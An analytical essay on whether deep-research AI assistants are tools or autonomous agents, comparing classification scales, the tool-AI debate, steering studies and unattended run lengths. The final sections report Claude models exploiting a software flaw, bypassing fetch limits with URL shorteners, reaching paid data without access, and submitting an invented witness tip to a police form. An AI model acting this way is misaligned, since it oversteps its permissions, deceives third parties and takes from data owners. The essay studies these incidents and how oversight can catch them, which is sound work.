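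Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, distinguish four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (a system's effect on its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They profile four systems, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo's self-driving car, but not a research assistant. Since they define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, a research assistant would rate fairly high on it. It would also rate fairly high on goal complexity, because it has to break a broad question into parts. Efficacy would be low for an assistant that only reads. Generality is harder to rate, because the assistant accepts questions on almost any subject but does only one kind of work.

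The profile is less convenient than a single level, but it suits regulators better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that holding very different agents to the same standards creates either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. A regulator with the full profile could see that a research assistant needs rules about unattended work more than rules about payments.

### Delegation and risk

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. Its "directive" pattern, in which a person hands over a whole task, counts as automation, and a one-shot research request fits that pattern. Working through a draft with Claude, or asking it to explain a finding, would count as augmentation.

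This is the only scale here with a category called "augmentation", but it covers only the conversation, so a one-shot request counts as automation whether the person then checks every citation or forwards the report unread.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. It lists seven types of agent and gives deep research as its example of "autonomous agents", which it describes as self-directed systems that need minimal human intervention. Another type, "knowledge assistants", covers tools that help people retrieve and synthesise information, and seems to fit deep research equally well.

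The organisation then scores its system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent that can only read or advise scores 1 for its authority to act. An agent that works with no real-time oversight scores 3 for autonomy, and a single 3 puts the system in the highest of three risk tiers. A one-shot assistant that scored 3 for autonomy and 1 for everything else would therefore be in the top tier, even though its average of about 1.2 is within the low-risk range.

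If a person can watch the run and intervene, the autonomy score falls to 2, and the assistant moves to the middle tier as long as it scores no 3 elsewhere. Access to third-party systems also scores 3, and an organisation might decide that searching the open web counts as such access. The assistant would then stay in the top tier however closely it was supervised.

### The verdicts side by side

Feng and colleagues, Staufer and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all explicitly classify deep research. The table lists their classifications. For the other scales, it shows where the criteria would place an assistant that only reads and reports to a person.

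| Scale | What it measures | Verdict on a deep-research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Which parts of a job the machine does | High for gathering and analysis, low for choosing and carrying out |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role during the work | Level 3 for Gemini; a one-shot run resembles level 4 or 5 |
| Staufer and colleagues | Whether a product is a highly capable, general agent | Fails alone for lack of write access; as a feature, levels 3 to 5 |
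| Chan and colleagues | Four characteristics that increase agency | More agentic than a search engine, but with little direct impact |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four separate dimensions of an agent | Fairly high autonomy and goal complexity, low efficacy |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | How much of a task a person hands over | Automation for a one-shot request |
| Liu and colleagues | Risk to an organisation | "Autonomous agent"; top risk tier if nobody oversees the run |

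Write access explains the sharpest conflict, between level 5 for a one-shot run and failure to qualify for the index. Feng and colleagues deliberately leave a system's powers out of their levels, so an assistant that can only read can still reach the top level. Staufer and colleagues set out to find the agents with the greatest influence on the world, and an assistant that changes nothing outside the conversation has less influence.

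Staufer and colleagues' index and Liu and colleagues' risk framework consider many of the same features, but the index excludes a product if one feature is missing, while the framework puts a system in the top tier if it has one high score. The index's rule produces a short list of the most powerful agents. The framework's rule suits a risk officer, who would rather examine a harmless system than miss a dangerous one. A government that copied its definition of an agent from either would also adopt its preference for leaving systems out or bringing them in.

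Anthropic's Economic Index and Parasuraman and colleagues' four-function model define the end of a task differently. The index treats the task as whatever the person asked for, so a machine that delivers the requested report has done all of it. The four-function model covers the work through to an action, so the same report completes only the first half.

None of these scales measures whether using the product improves the reader's judgment, although that is half of what augmentation means. Staufer and colleagues rate the deep-research feature at levels 3 to 5, near the top of the autonomy scale, but used it as an augmentation tool when compiling their index. They used ChatGPT's deep research and the research modes of Claude and Gemini to suggest products, and then human experts examined the candidates and decided which ones to include.

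## Who sets the goal and who chooses the sub-questions

Staufer and colleagues decided what their index was for and used research assistants to find products for it. The assistants chose where to look. Most people who use research assistants divide the work this way.

A deep-research run involves three decisions: what to ask, which sub-questions and sources to pursue, and whether to start the run. In an ordinary chat, the person submitting a request decides what to ask and whether to start at the same time. These two decisions are separate when a timer or another program submits the request.

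### One request, two reports

*Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical analyst who asks an AI system to "summarize the top complaints about our products". The system has to decide what counts as a complaint. It could look at reviews with low star ratings, or read every review and pick out the ones that mention a problem.

Suppose the company sells kettles and has 1,000 reviews. Sixty of them give one or two stars, and 40 of those complain about late delivery. Another 300 give four stars but mention a stiff lid. The system will report late delivery as the top complaint if it goes by ratings, or the lid if it goes by the text. Either report would answer the request with correct figures, but the system's interpretation of the analyst's question would determine whether the manager goes to the courier or the designer.

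People often leave out details like these. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research assistant, and found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a request after reading the answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information that the original lacked. The original had left out the scope, such as a period or place, in 45 per cent of these 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference, such as a criterion for comparing options, in 33 per cent. The sample can't show how common vague requests are, because it contains only reworded requests, but it suggests that people sometimes need to read an answer before they know what they should have asked.

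Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three assistants. In one question, about the risk of bleeding around the brain, they replaced "NSAIDs", a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, with "pain relievers", which also covers paracetamol, a drug the original question excluded. An AI judge scored every answer against the needs expressed in the original question.

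Removing even one important detail from the request made the answers fit those needs significantly worse. But the proportion of cited documents that supported the claims did not fall significantly in the two assistants whose citations were checked. A vague request therefore tends to produce a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question, and a reader who checks every citation may not notice.

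The assistants often failed to recognise that a request was incomplete, and even when they did recognise it, they often carried on without asking. Their search queries drew less on the user's words and more on what Wen and colleagues take to be knowledge from training. In such cases, part of the goal comes from what the model has learned to expect of people who ask that sort of question, rather than from the user or a deliberate choice by the developer.

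### The debate over tool AI

AI safety researchers were debating a similar division of labour more than a decade before these products appeared. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised a charity working on the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

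Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then presents the calculation to the user, whereas an agent takes the action. He thought that a very advanced AI could be extraordinarily useful even if it only presented its calculations, and that it would be much safer. A tool in his sense has no overarching aim, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

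A deep-research assistant also stops at the presentation, but it adds to D throughout the run, and each addition affects what it looks for next. Karnofsky had already answered the objection that collecting data is a kind of action and could be dangerous. He said a tool could treat D as fixed and recommend further collection to its user, or it could have a predetermined set of safe actions for collecting more, such as using Google's programming interface. He added that people could stop reviewing particular steps as they saw them work as intended. An assistant that only searches, reads and reports fits that description well, so it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition.

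Critics replied within months that an instruction to only make suggestions hides most of the difficulty. No program can examine every option on a hard problem, so its suggestion depends on which options its search happens to reach as well as on what the user wants. Somebody or something also has to choose what to include when explaining the suggestion, because a full account of why a chess program moved a pawn would contain billions of possible sequences of moves. A research report has the same two limits, since it can cover only the pages the system opened and mentions only some of what they contained.

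Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that choose their own actions will give better answers, even to people who only want information. Such a system can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep computing and which data to get next. Gwern cites theoretical results on a simple learning problem. The number of examples a system needs to reduce its error rate to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if it doesn't choose them, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) if it can choose each one.

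An example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose a company changed its refund policy once, and an archive holds 1,024 dated copies of the policy page, the oldest with the old policy and the newest with the new one. A researcher who must decide in advance which copies to read has to include nearly all of them to be sure of finding the exact change. A researcher who can choose each copy after reading the last one can open the middle copy, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, reading at most ten copies. Few research questions divide this neatly, but the advantage still comes from using each answer to decide where to look next.

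Gwern also argues that competition favors agents. People want to reach their destination more than they want good directions, so they will tend to prefer systems that act. An agent can also decline to act and behave as a tool, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has had enough experience to learn when acting helps.

Drexler (2019) takes a different view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern lists among the essay's links as an argument that tools will win economically. Drexler thinks of AI as a collection of services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A machine translation system, for example, benefits from knowing about chemistry, sport and history, but however much it knows, its task is still to turn one text into another. He also expected senior people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because they could choose quickly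 from a menu of good options, and handing over the choice would bring growing risks and little benefit.

Deep-research assistants support Gwern's view that systems get better answers when they choose each step as they go. One Useful Thing's comparison and the failed prototypes from Tobin's startup both point this way, though they are informal evidence. The products also fit Drexler's account of a bounded service. The assistant has wide freedom to choose its methods, but each run has a limited budget and ends with a report, and the assistant has no lasting goal beyond the task.

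Karnofsky's reassurance about trickery holds up less well, because it assumed a program that maximises nothing. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so if confident, polished reports score well, the system may learn to produce them even when the evidence is thin. Drexler points out that rewards shape a system during training but play no part in its later work, so the finished system need not be seeking them. This answers the fear that an assistant might scheme, but it could still have learned bad habits in training. Drexler also warned that competition might favour AI systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

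### Letting people change the sub-questions

Several research groups have built assistants that let people intervene during a run. Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began *InterDeepResearch* by watching eight frequent users of existing products. Each participant chose a task they would want to take part in, ran it on their preferred product, and said aloud when and how they would have intervened.

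All eight participants wanted to steer the research as it happened. One had noticed runs drifting off course and could only "watch helplessly". Another wanted to tell the assistant to search more broadly when it got stuck in details, or to follow up a discovery in depth. Participants also had trouble seeing what the assistant was doing and tracing its conclusions to their sources.

Pan and colleagues then built a system that displays the run as a conversation, as a graph of how each step depends on others, and as cards containing the material found. The user can stop the run at any point and give new instructions. In their illustration, a headhunter wants to find the Chinese founders in one intake of a startup programme. The assistant searches haphazardly, so she stops it and suggests finding a complete list of the companies first. Later she notices it is looking up companies that don't exist,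 and tells it to stick to the list. She changes the method but not the question, using professional knowledge she hadn't thought to put in the request.

Fifteen frequent users tried the system on one set task and one of their own, then rated it from 1 to 5. Average ratings were 4.80 for making the research process clear, 4.40 for flexible steering and 4.47 for satisfaction with the results. On steering, eight people gave a 5, five gave a 4 and two gave a 3. There was no comparison group, so participants compared the system with other products from memory, and nobody scored the accuracy of the results. One participant was confident that the report was truthful because trust had built up during the collaboration, which is a reason to measure accuracy as well as satisfaction.

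On two benchmarks of difficult search questions, xbench-DeepSearch and Seal-0, Pan and colleagues' system was more accurate than the research products of Perplexity and Google. But it ran without user intervention, so the scores don't measure the effect of steering.

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an assistant that keeps its plan in a document. The user can pause the run, edit the plan or any other file, and resume. The assistant scored 70.91 per cent on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, against 67.36 per cent for OpenAI's deep research. It scored 74.09 per cent on the separate test set. Yang and Weng conclude that collaboration improves capability, but they too ran every test without human intervention. Their results support a narrower claim, that a system can offer extensive controls and still perform well when nobody uses them.

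Russo and colleagues designed Carnot for questions about an organisation's own data. It turns a request into a series of steps and displays each as a cell in an electronic notebook. The user can approve or criticise the plan before anything runs, then run the steps one at a time. In the complaints example, the analyst runs the first few steps and sees that the system is filtering by the ratings column and ignoring the text of the reviews. She rewrites that instruction, and Carnot continues from there without repeating the earlier work. With an ordinary assistant, she would have had to wait for the finished report to find out that her request had been misinterpreted, and she would have had to work that out from the report itself.

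### Does steering cost accuracy?

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on steering. It took 100 research requests, each with a finished report as a target, and shortened them by 10 to 90 per cent. Seven models researched each shortened request twice, once alone and once able to ask the user up to five rounds of questions. Another AI model played the user and answered from the target report, which the researching model couldn't see.

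When the models could ask questions, their reports came closer to the target by an average of 6.39 points on a 100-point scale, and every model improved. Some improvement was almost inevitable because the stand-in user had the target report. The reports got better in 74.4 per cent of cases but, more surprisingly, got worse in 19.9 per cent. Feng, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models asked and how well they used the replies.

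The choice of model mattered more than the chance to ask questions. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose the most when it could ask, from 54.81 to 65.78, but GPT-5.1 scored 75.59 without asking any. Interaction also usually raised the price of a report, from about $0.99 to $2.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only slightly for most of the other models.

These scores measure how closely a report matched what one user wanted, so a report can score perfectly and still be false. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that systems that asked better clarifying questions also wrote better final reports, but more capable systems could simply be better at both. So steering usually brings a report closer to what the person needs, but we still don't know whether it makes the facts more or less accurate. Nothing in these experiments suggests that it makes them much less accurate.

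A person may be most useful for noticing problems that the system's own search can't detect. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes one researcher who sent an AI system 178 steering messages during a month of work on computer models of cells, a longer and broader project than a deep-research run. The most valuable intervention concerned a score that had stayed at zero in all 108 complete results from one run. Because the score never moved, it couldn't show whether a change had helped. The system's search therefore passed over it, but the researcher recognized that the constant zero was itself the problem.

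### Runs that no person starts

A program can start a research run by itself, as in the nightly jobs and automated pipelines that Haas and Tadepalli describe, and users can't steer a run they don't know about. Whether a person has still set the goal depends on how the program gets its question.

In the simplest arrangement, an analyst writes a request for news of lawsuits against 12 suppliers, and a timer submits it every night. The analyst chooses the question and decides once to start the search, which then runs 365 times a year. Nobody checks each evening whether the question is still worth answering, so if the company drops a supplier in March, reports on it will keep arriving until somebody edits the list.

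Purchasing software could also submit a request whenever a new supplier registers, inserting the supplier's name into a standard question. A person has decided what kind of question to ask, but each registration determines which supplier it is about and when it is submitted.

A person is least involved in a research run when another agent writes the question. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to reduce the company's supply risks. The agent decides that it needs a report on port strikes, orders one from a research assistant and uses the findings to draft new contracts. The question about strikes is the research assistant's goal, but it is only a sub-question of the office agent's task. The manager set only the broader goal and may never know that the research took place.

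The research assistant does the same work in all these cases, so it remains a bounded service in Drexler's sense. But Drexler noted that people or AI agents with much broader goals could use such services. Someone who looked only at the assistant would miss the goal that its report serves.

Gwern's point about competition is strongest here, because waiting for a person can take longer than the research. If the research takes m minutes and the person takes h, removing the person makes the whole job (m + h)/m times as fast. A 30-minute run with five minutes of plan review would be only about 1.17 times as fast without the review. If the plan is ready at 6 p.m. and the person approves it at 9 the next morning, the job would be 31 times as fast without the wait.

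Review can also save time by preventing a run that answers the wrong question. Suppose review adds h minutes to a run of m minutes, and p is the chance that an unreviewed run misreads the request and has to start again. The expected time without review is m(1 + p), so review is quicker overall when p is greater than h/m. If review takes five minutes and a run takes 30, review saves time when more than one request in six would otherwise go wrong. If the run has to wait overnight for review, review never saves time. This calculation assumes that review catches every misreading and that somebody would notice a misread report, which the kettle manager might not.

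### What the criterion can decide

Who chooses the sub-questions is a poor basis for a rule that separates tools from agents. The system makes nearly all of these choices in every commercial deep-research product, so the rule would classify every product as an agent. It would distinguish only unusual arrangements, such as an analyst working through Carnot one step at a time.

It is easier to classify a run by who or what started it, because a log can record whether the request came from a person, a timer or another program. The ministry that wants sign-off for agents could let staff submit their own requests freely and require approval for any program that writes requests. This rule would identify runs that no person chose to start, regardless of the product's name or marketing.

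Knowing who set the goal would not be enough to identify augmentation. A buyer who receives an unrequested report on a port strike may read it closely and make a better decision, although no person set the question. A manager may set the goal, as Licklider wanted, by writing a precise request, but then sign the recommendation without reading the reasons, leaving the evaluation to the machine.

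## How long the assistant works unattended

A deep-research assistant works alone during a run, and it seems more autonomous the longer it can do so. The length of a run can mean the elapsed time, the hours a person would have needed for the same work, or the number of decisions the system makes before anyone checks on it. A report on TPUs might take 20 minutes, replace a day of an analyst's work and involve 240 decisions. People often confuse these measures, even though one can increase while another decreases.

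### Minutes, hours and decisions

Runs are fairly short. OpenAI's took 5 to 30 minutes at launch. Google sets a maximum of 60 minutes for its developer version and expects most tasks to finish within 20. Under that limit, the nightly job that Haas and Tadepalli describe can't be a single all-night run. A run that starts at midnight must end by 1 a.m., and the report is then ready for the analysts. A company would need at least eight runs in a row to fill the hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

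OpenAI said at launch that deep research does in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. Experts who rated its work on difficult tasks in their own fields judged that it had automated several hours of investigation. By a rough count, a typical run of Google's assistant involves 240 decisions, and a run of the more thorough version involves as many as 480.

A faster model shortens the time a run takes without changing the decisions or the report. Anthropic sells a mode of one of its models that writes 2.5 times as fast as the standard version. If writing speed were the only limit, a 50-minute run would take 20 minutes in that mode. Dividing the work has a similar effect, since four searchers working at once can do 40 minutes of searching in 10.

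Human hours are also a poor guide to what an assistant can do alone. In its launch tests, OpenAI found that the pass rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours a person would need, and concluded that models and people find different things hard. Copying the opening hours of 300 museums, for instance, would take a person days but needs little judgement. An expert might need only ten minutes to decide which of two conflicting studies to trust, but an assistant could easily get that wrong. The pass rate also rose as OpenAI raised the maximum number of tool calls, which are the model's searches, page visits and program runs.

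### How long people let a coding agent run

The most detailed evidence on unattended work comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, because it could follow whole sessions. It also examined 998,481 tool calls from systems that other companies had built on its models, but could only look at each call on its own. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the sessions and tool calls and did not read them.

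Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall came from a rapid influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

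The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain it, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may adopt a new model gradually, which would also produce a smooth curve.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they stop checking every step and start watching for trouble.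 Some of the change may have other causes. The default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike handing over control may give up before they reach 750 sessions.

The agent also limits the length of its own turns. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). A 45-minute turn is therefore one that neither the user nor the agent saw a need to interrupt.

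On other companies' systems, people seemed to be less involved when the work was harder. Claude detected some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

This evidence is mainly about coding. Claude Code's users overwhelmingly write software, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the other sample. Anthropic points out that programmers can test and review code before releasing it. It adds that people may hand over control more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A research report is closer to those fields, since no one can run it to see whether it works. Research assistants also run searches without requiring approval for each one, so their users have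 no habit of approving each step to give up.

### Why the clock times don't match METR's task lengths

Readers could easily compare Anthropic's figure with the time horizon published by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this horizon as the length of the tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate, such as 50 per cent. Length here means the time a person would need, which METR estimates by having skilled people do the tasks. The 50 per cent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

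METR and Anthropic measure different things, so their figures don't show that people let the model work for only a seventh of the time it could manage. If the model finished a five-hour task in 20 minutes, METR would record five hours and Anthropic 20 minutes. METR's tests also involve no user and no real-world consequences, while in Claude Code the agent stops to ask questions and the user can interrupt.

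Anthropic acknowledges these points but still concludes that the two measures together suggest people give models less freedom than they could handle. Its internal figures are better evidence for this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. However, the models were also improving during those months.

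### OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers can cause the same confusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent workday. Fortune (2026) described this as "more than three days of research output", but eight hours spent on a failed experiment also count as an agent workday. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours of running time a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once.

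In November, OpenAI published figures on how often the agents succeed alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for October:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The hours are estimates of human effort, so a task in the top row may have taken an agent ten minutes. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a language model estimated this kind of figure from transcripts, and the company called the results directional rather than exact. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to stop delegating tasks the agent was likely to fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

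OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) covers coding agents that help develop AI, not assistants that write reports. The agents succeeded alone 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. Because success rates differ this much within one company's coding work, a buyer can't infer from the 46 per cent how often a deep-research assistant will produce a good report.

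According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. A claim that any agent "can do" a six-hour task could therefore mean that it succeeds alone or that it succeeds with human help along the way.

### Do small errors add up?

The number of decisions seems to matter because each one is another chance to go wrong. If a system gets each decision right with probability r, and the decisions are independent, the chance that it gets all n right is rⁿ. At 99 per cent reliability, that chance is about 37 per cent for 100 decisions, 13 per cent for 200, and 9 per cent for the 240 in a typical Google run. To get all 240 right even half the time, the system would need to be about 99.7 per cent reliable on each decision.

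OpenAI's pass rate rose as it allowed more tool calls, whereas by this calculation it should have fallen, because longer runs would almost always fail. The rise is probably partly because OpenAI trained the model to backtrack, so it can recover from a wrong turn. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one decision in 1,000 leaves lasting damage, and the chance of completing 200 decisions without lasting damage rises from 13 to 82 per cent. Many mistakes, such as opening a useless page, also do no lasting damage even without repair.

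Independence is also a poor assumption because mistakes tend to occur together. In an extreme case, the system might misread one request in 100 and make every decision in that run wrongly, but make no mistakes in the other 99. Averaged over all the runs, each decision would still be 99 per cent reliable. But 99 per cent of the runs would be flawless, instead of the 13 per cent expected if mistakes were independent, and the remaining run would be worthless. The system that reads only the star ratings of kettle reviews fails in this way, because its later steps can all be correct but based on a misreading of the request.

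Backtracking doesn't help much with that kind of failure, because the system has to notice that something is wrong before it can go back. It can easily notice a dead link but may miss a false document that reads like a true one, such as those Zhu and colleagues planted. More time therefore helps an assistant recover only from the mistakes it notices.

### Programs that run all night

Working unattended for a long time is not enough to make a system an autonomous agent, since much ordinary software does the same. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, may work unattended on a large project for hours. A climate simulation can run for weeks and do calculations that would take a person many lifetimes. Hardly anyone would call either one an agent, though both run longer than any deep-research assistant and do work that would take a person more hours.

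Counting decisions distinguishes research assistants from simulations and compilers only if "decision" is defined narrowly. A simulation performs billions of steps, but its equations fix each one in advance. A compiler chooses between ways of arranging the code, but every acceptable choice must produce a program that does what the programmer wrote, so the programmer seldom needs to care which it picked. A research assistant chooses between sources that may lead to different conclusions, and the request doesn't determine which conclusion is right. The relevant measure of how long it works unattended is the number of such choices it makes before a person looks at its work.

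A long unattended run is not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks of a computer system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for users scored 3.2 and 4.4. The ratings are rough, and Anthropic treats them only as comparisons, but they suggest that how independently a system works is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

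Even when the other features of a set-up are known, duration still matters because it affects whether anybody is present to interrupt. People will watch a 30-second search, but OpenAI told its users at launch that they could step away during a run and wait for a notification.

How long the assistant works unattended also affects how much work a late correction wastes. Suppose a run of 240 decisions includes one mistake that makes all the later work useless. The mistake is equally likely to happen at any point, and a person would spot it at the next check. If the person checks only at the end, the assistant makes about 120 decisions on average after the mistake. If the person checks after every 60 decisions, the average falls to about 30.

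Checking every decision would eliminate almost all the waste, but at ten seconds each, 240 approvals would take 40 minutes, longer than most runs. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the arithmetic supports its advice here. A regulator who wanted a numerical limit would do better to cap the number of decisions between checks than the number of minutes, because a faster model could make more decisions within a time limit without giving anyone another chance to intervene. Each check would still have to show the person enough to recognise a wrong turn.

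## What the assistant can change and whether it can be undone

If someone checks a run late and finds a mistake, only the assistant's work is wasted, as long as the assistant has changed nothing outside the conversation. If the assistant only reads, at worst it produces a bad report, which the user can throw away.

The strongest argument for calling a deep-research assistant an augmentation tool is that it can't act on the world, which is true however independently it works. None of the 240 decisions in a typical Google run takes effect in the world, so it matters less that nobody approved them. The argument still holds if the product's model is replaced, because the new model can't send an email if the software gives it no way to send one. A regulator can check this by looking at the product's permissions. The AI Agent Index relied on the same distinction when it required write access.

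But a reader can act on a report without judging it, so the argument doesn't prove that the assistant is an augmentation tool. The premise that the assistant only reads has also become less certain since February 2025, because the products can now access much more than public web pages.

### From the open web to an email account

At launch, OpenAI's assistant could read the open web and any files the user uploaded. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI offered deep research as part of ChatGPT agent, with a visual browser that lets the agent click and type as well as read. Users switched it on by selecting "agent mode". The original version stayed in the tools menu, so users could submit the same request to either version from the same chat window. OpenAI's note on the upgrade doesn't specify which of the agent's actions need the user's confirmation.

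In February 2026, OpenAI let users connect deep research to any app or any service that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to communicate with outside tools. This gave the assistant access to private data. OpenAI lets it read from connected apps but not change anything in them, so users have no changes there to confirm.

Google added MCP to its developer version in April. According to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*, developers can connect their own data or a financial data feed, and the agent accepts any tool definition (a description of what a tool does and what input it needs). Whether Google's agent is read-only therefore depends on what the developer has connected. A tool that looks up share prices only reads data, but a developer could in principle also connect one that buys shares. The approval step The Decoder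 describes is plan review, which doesn't cover each later use of a tool.

Google went further in October with Gemini agent, a general work agent for business customers. Li (2026) quotes Google's advice to "give it objectives, not instructions" in *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as 'universal agent for work'*. The agent can write and run code and work inside apps such as Gmail, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent*. Hale (2026) reports in *Google reveals Gemini Agents* that the agents will also get their own Gmail accounts.

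Gemini agent is separate from Gemini Deep Research, but it also answers questions and does office research. A manager who asks it for a market report is using a system with write access that the report doesn't need. Sood (2026), in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, reports that it completes tasks across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365 "without constant user input". That phrase doesn't specify when the agent asks for approval. The manager still decides what leaves the company if the agent asks before sending each email, but if it asks only before payments, it can send a customer a false claim that the manager hasn't read.

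### What Claude did on live websites

Some evidence of what can go wrong comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic found four kinds of behaviour in its Claude models:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- They got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, which works like a digital key.
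- They used URL shorteners, services that create short web addresses, to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test, according to Anthropic's description quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

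Persistence doesn't explain this case well, because the model doesn't seem to have met an obstacle. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The people who wrote the list anticipated many harmful actions, but not an invented witness statement.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, 81 days later. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and then report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes it as two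 months.

A review of old transcripts, rather than live monitoring, uncovered most of the cases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. Anthropic later widened it to tests in which the model could have reached the internet. It looked for serious incidents first, so a false tip with little effect would come to light late.

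Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. It is also changing its training, and says the new tools blocked every case it described. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often this happens. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. That is fair for the tip, which the police website marked as spam, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that.

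Unlike in a consumer research run, the model in these tests invented the task itself, and no user was waiting for the result. The model could also submit forms, which an assistant limited to searching and reading can't do. The Philadelphia case is therefore poor evidence about Gemini Deep Research or the ordinary deep-research feature in ChatGPT. It is more relevant to agent mode and office agents, which can type into websites.

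### When reading changes something

Two of Anthropic's four categories are closer to research, because the model was trying to get information. A research assistant often encounters a page it can't open or a database that charges for access. It can report the gap, look elsewhere or try to get around the barrier. If its training rewarded only good answers, getting around the barrier could have scored better than reporting the gap. None of this requires write access in the usual sense, but using a URL shortener normally creates a new address on somebody else's service, and querying a paid database without paying takes something from its owner.

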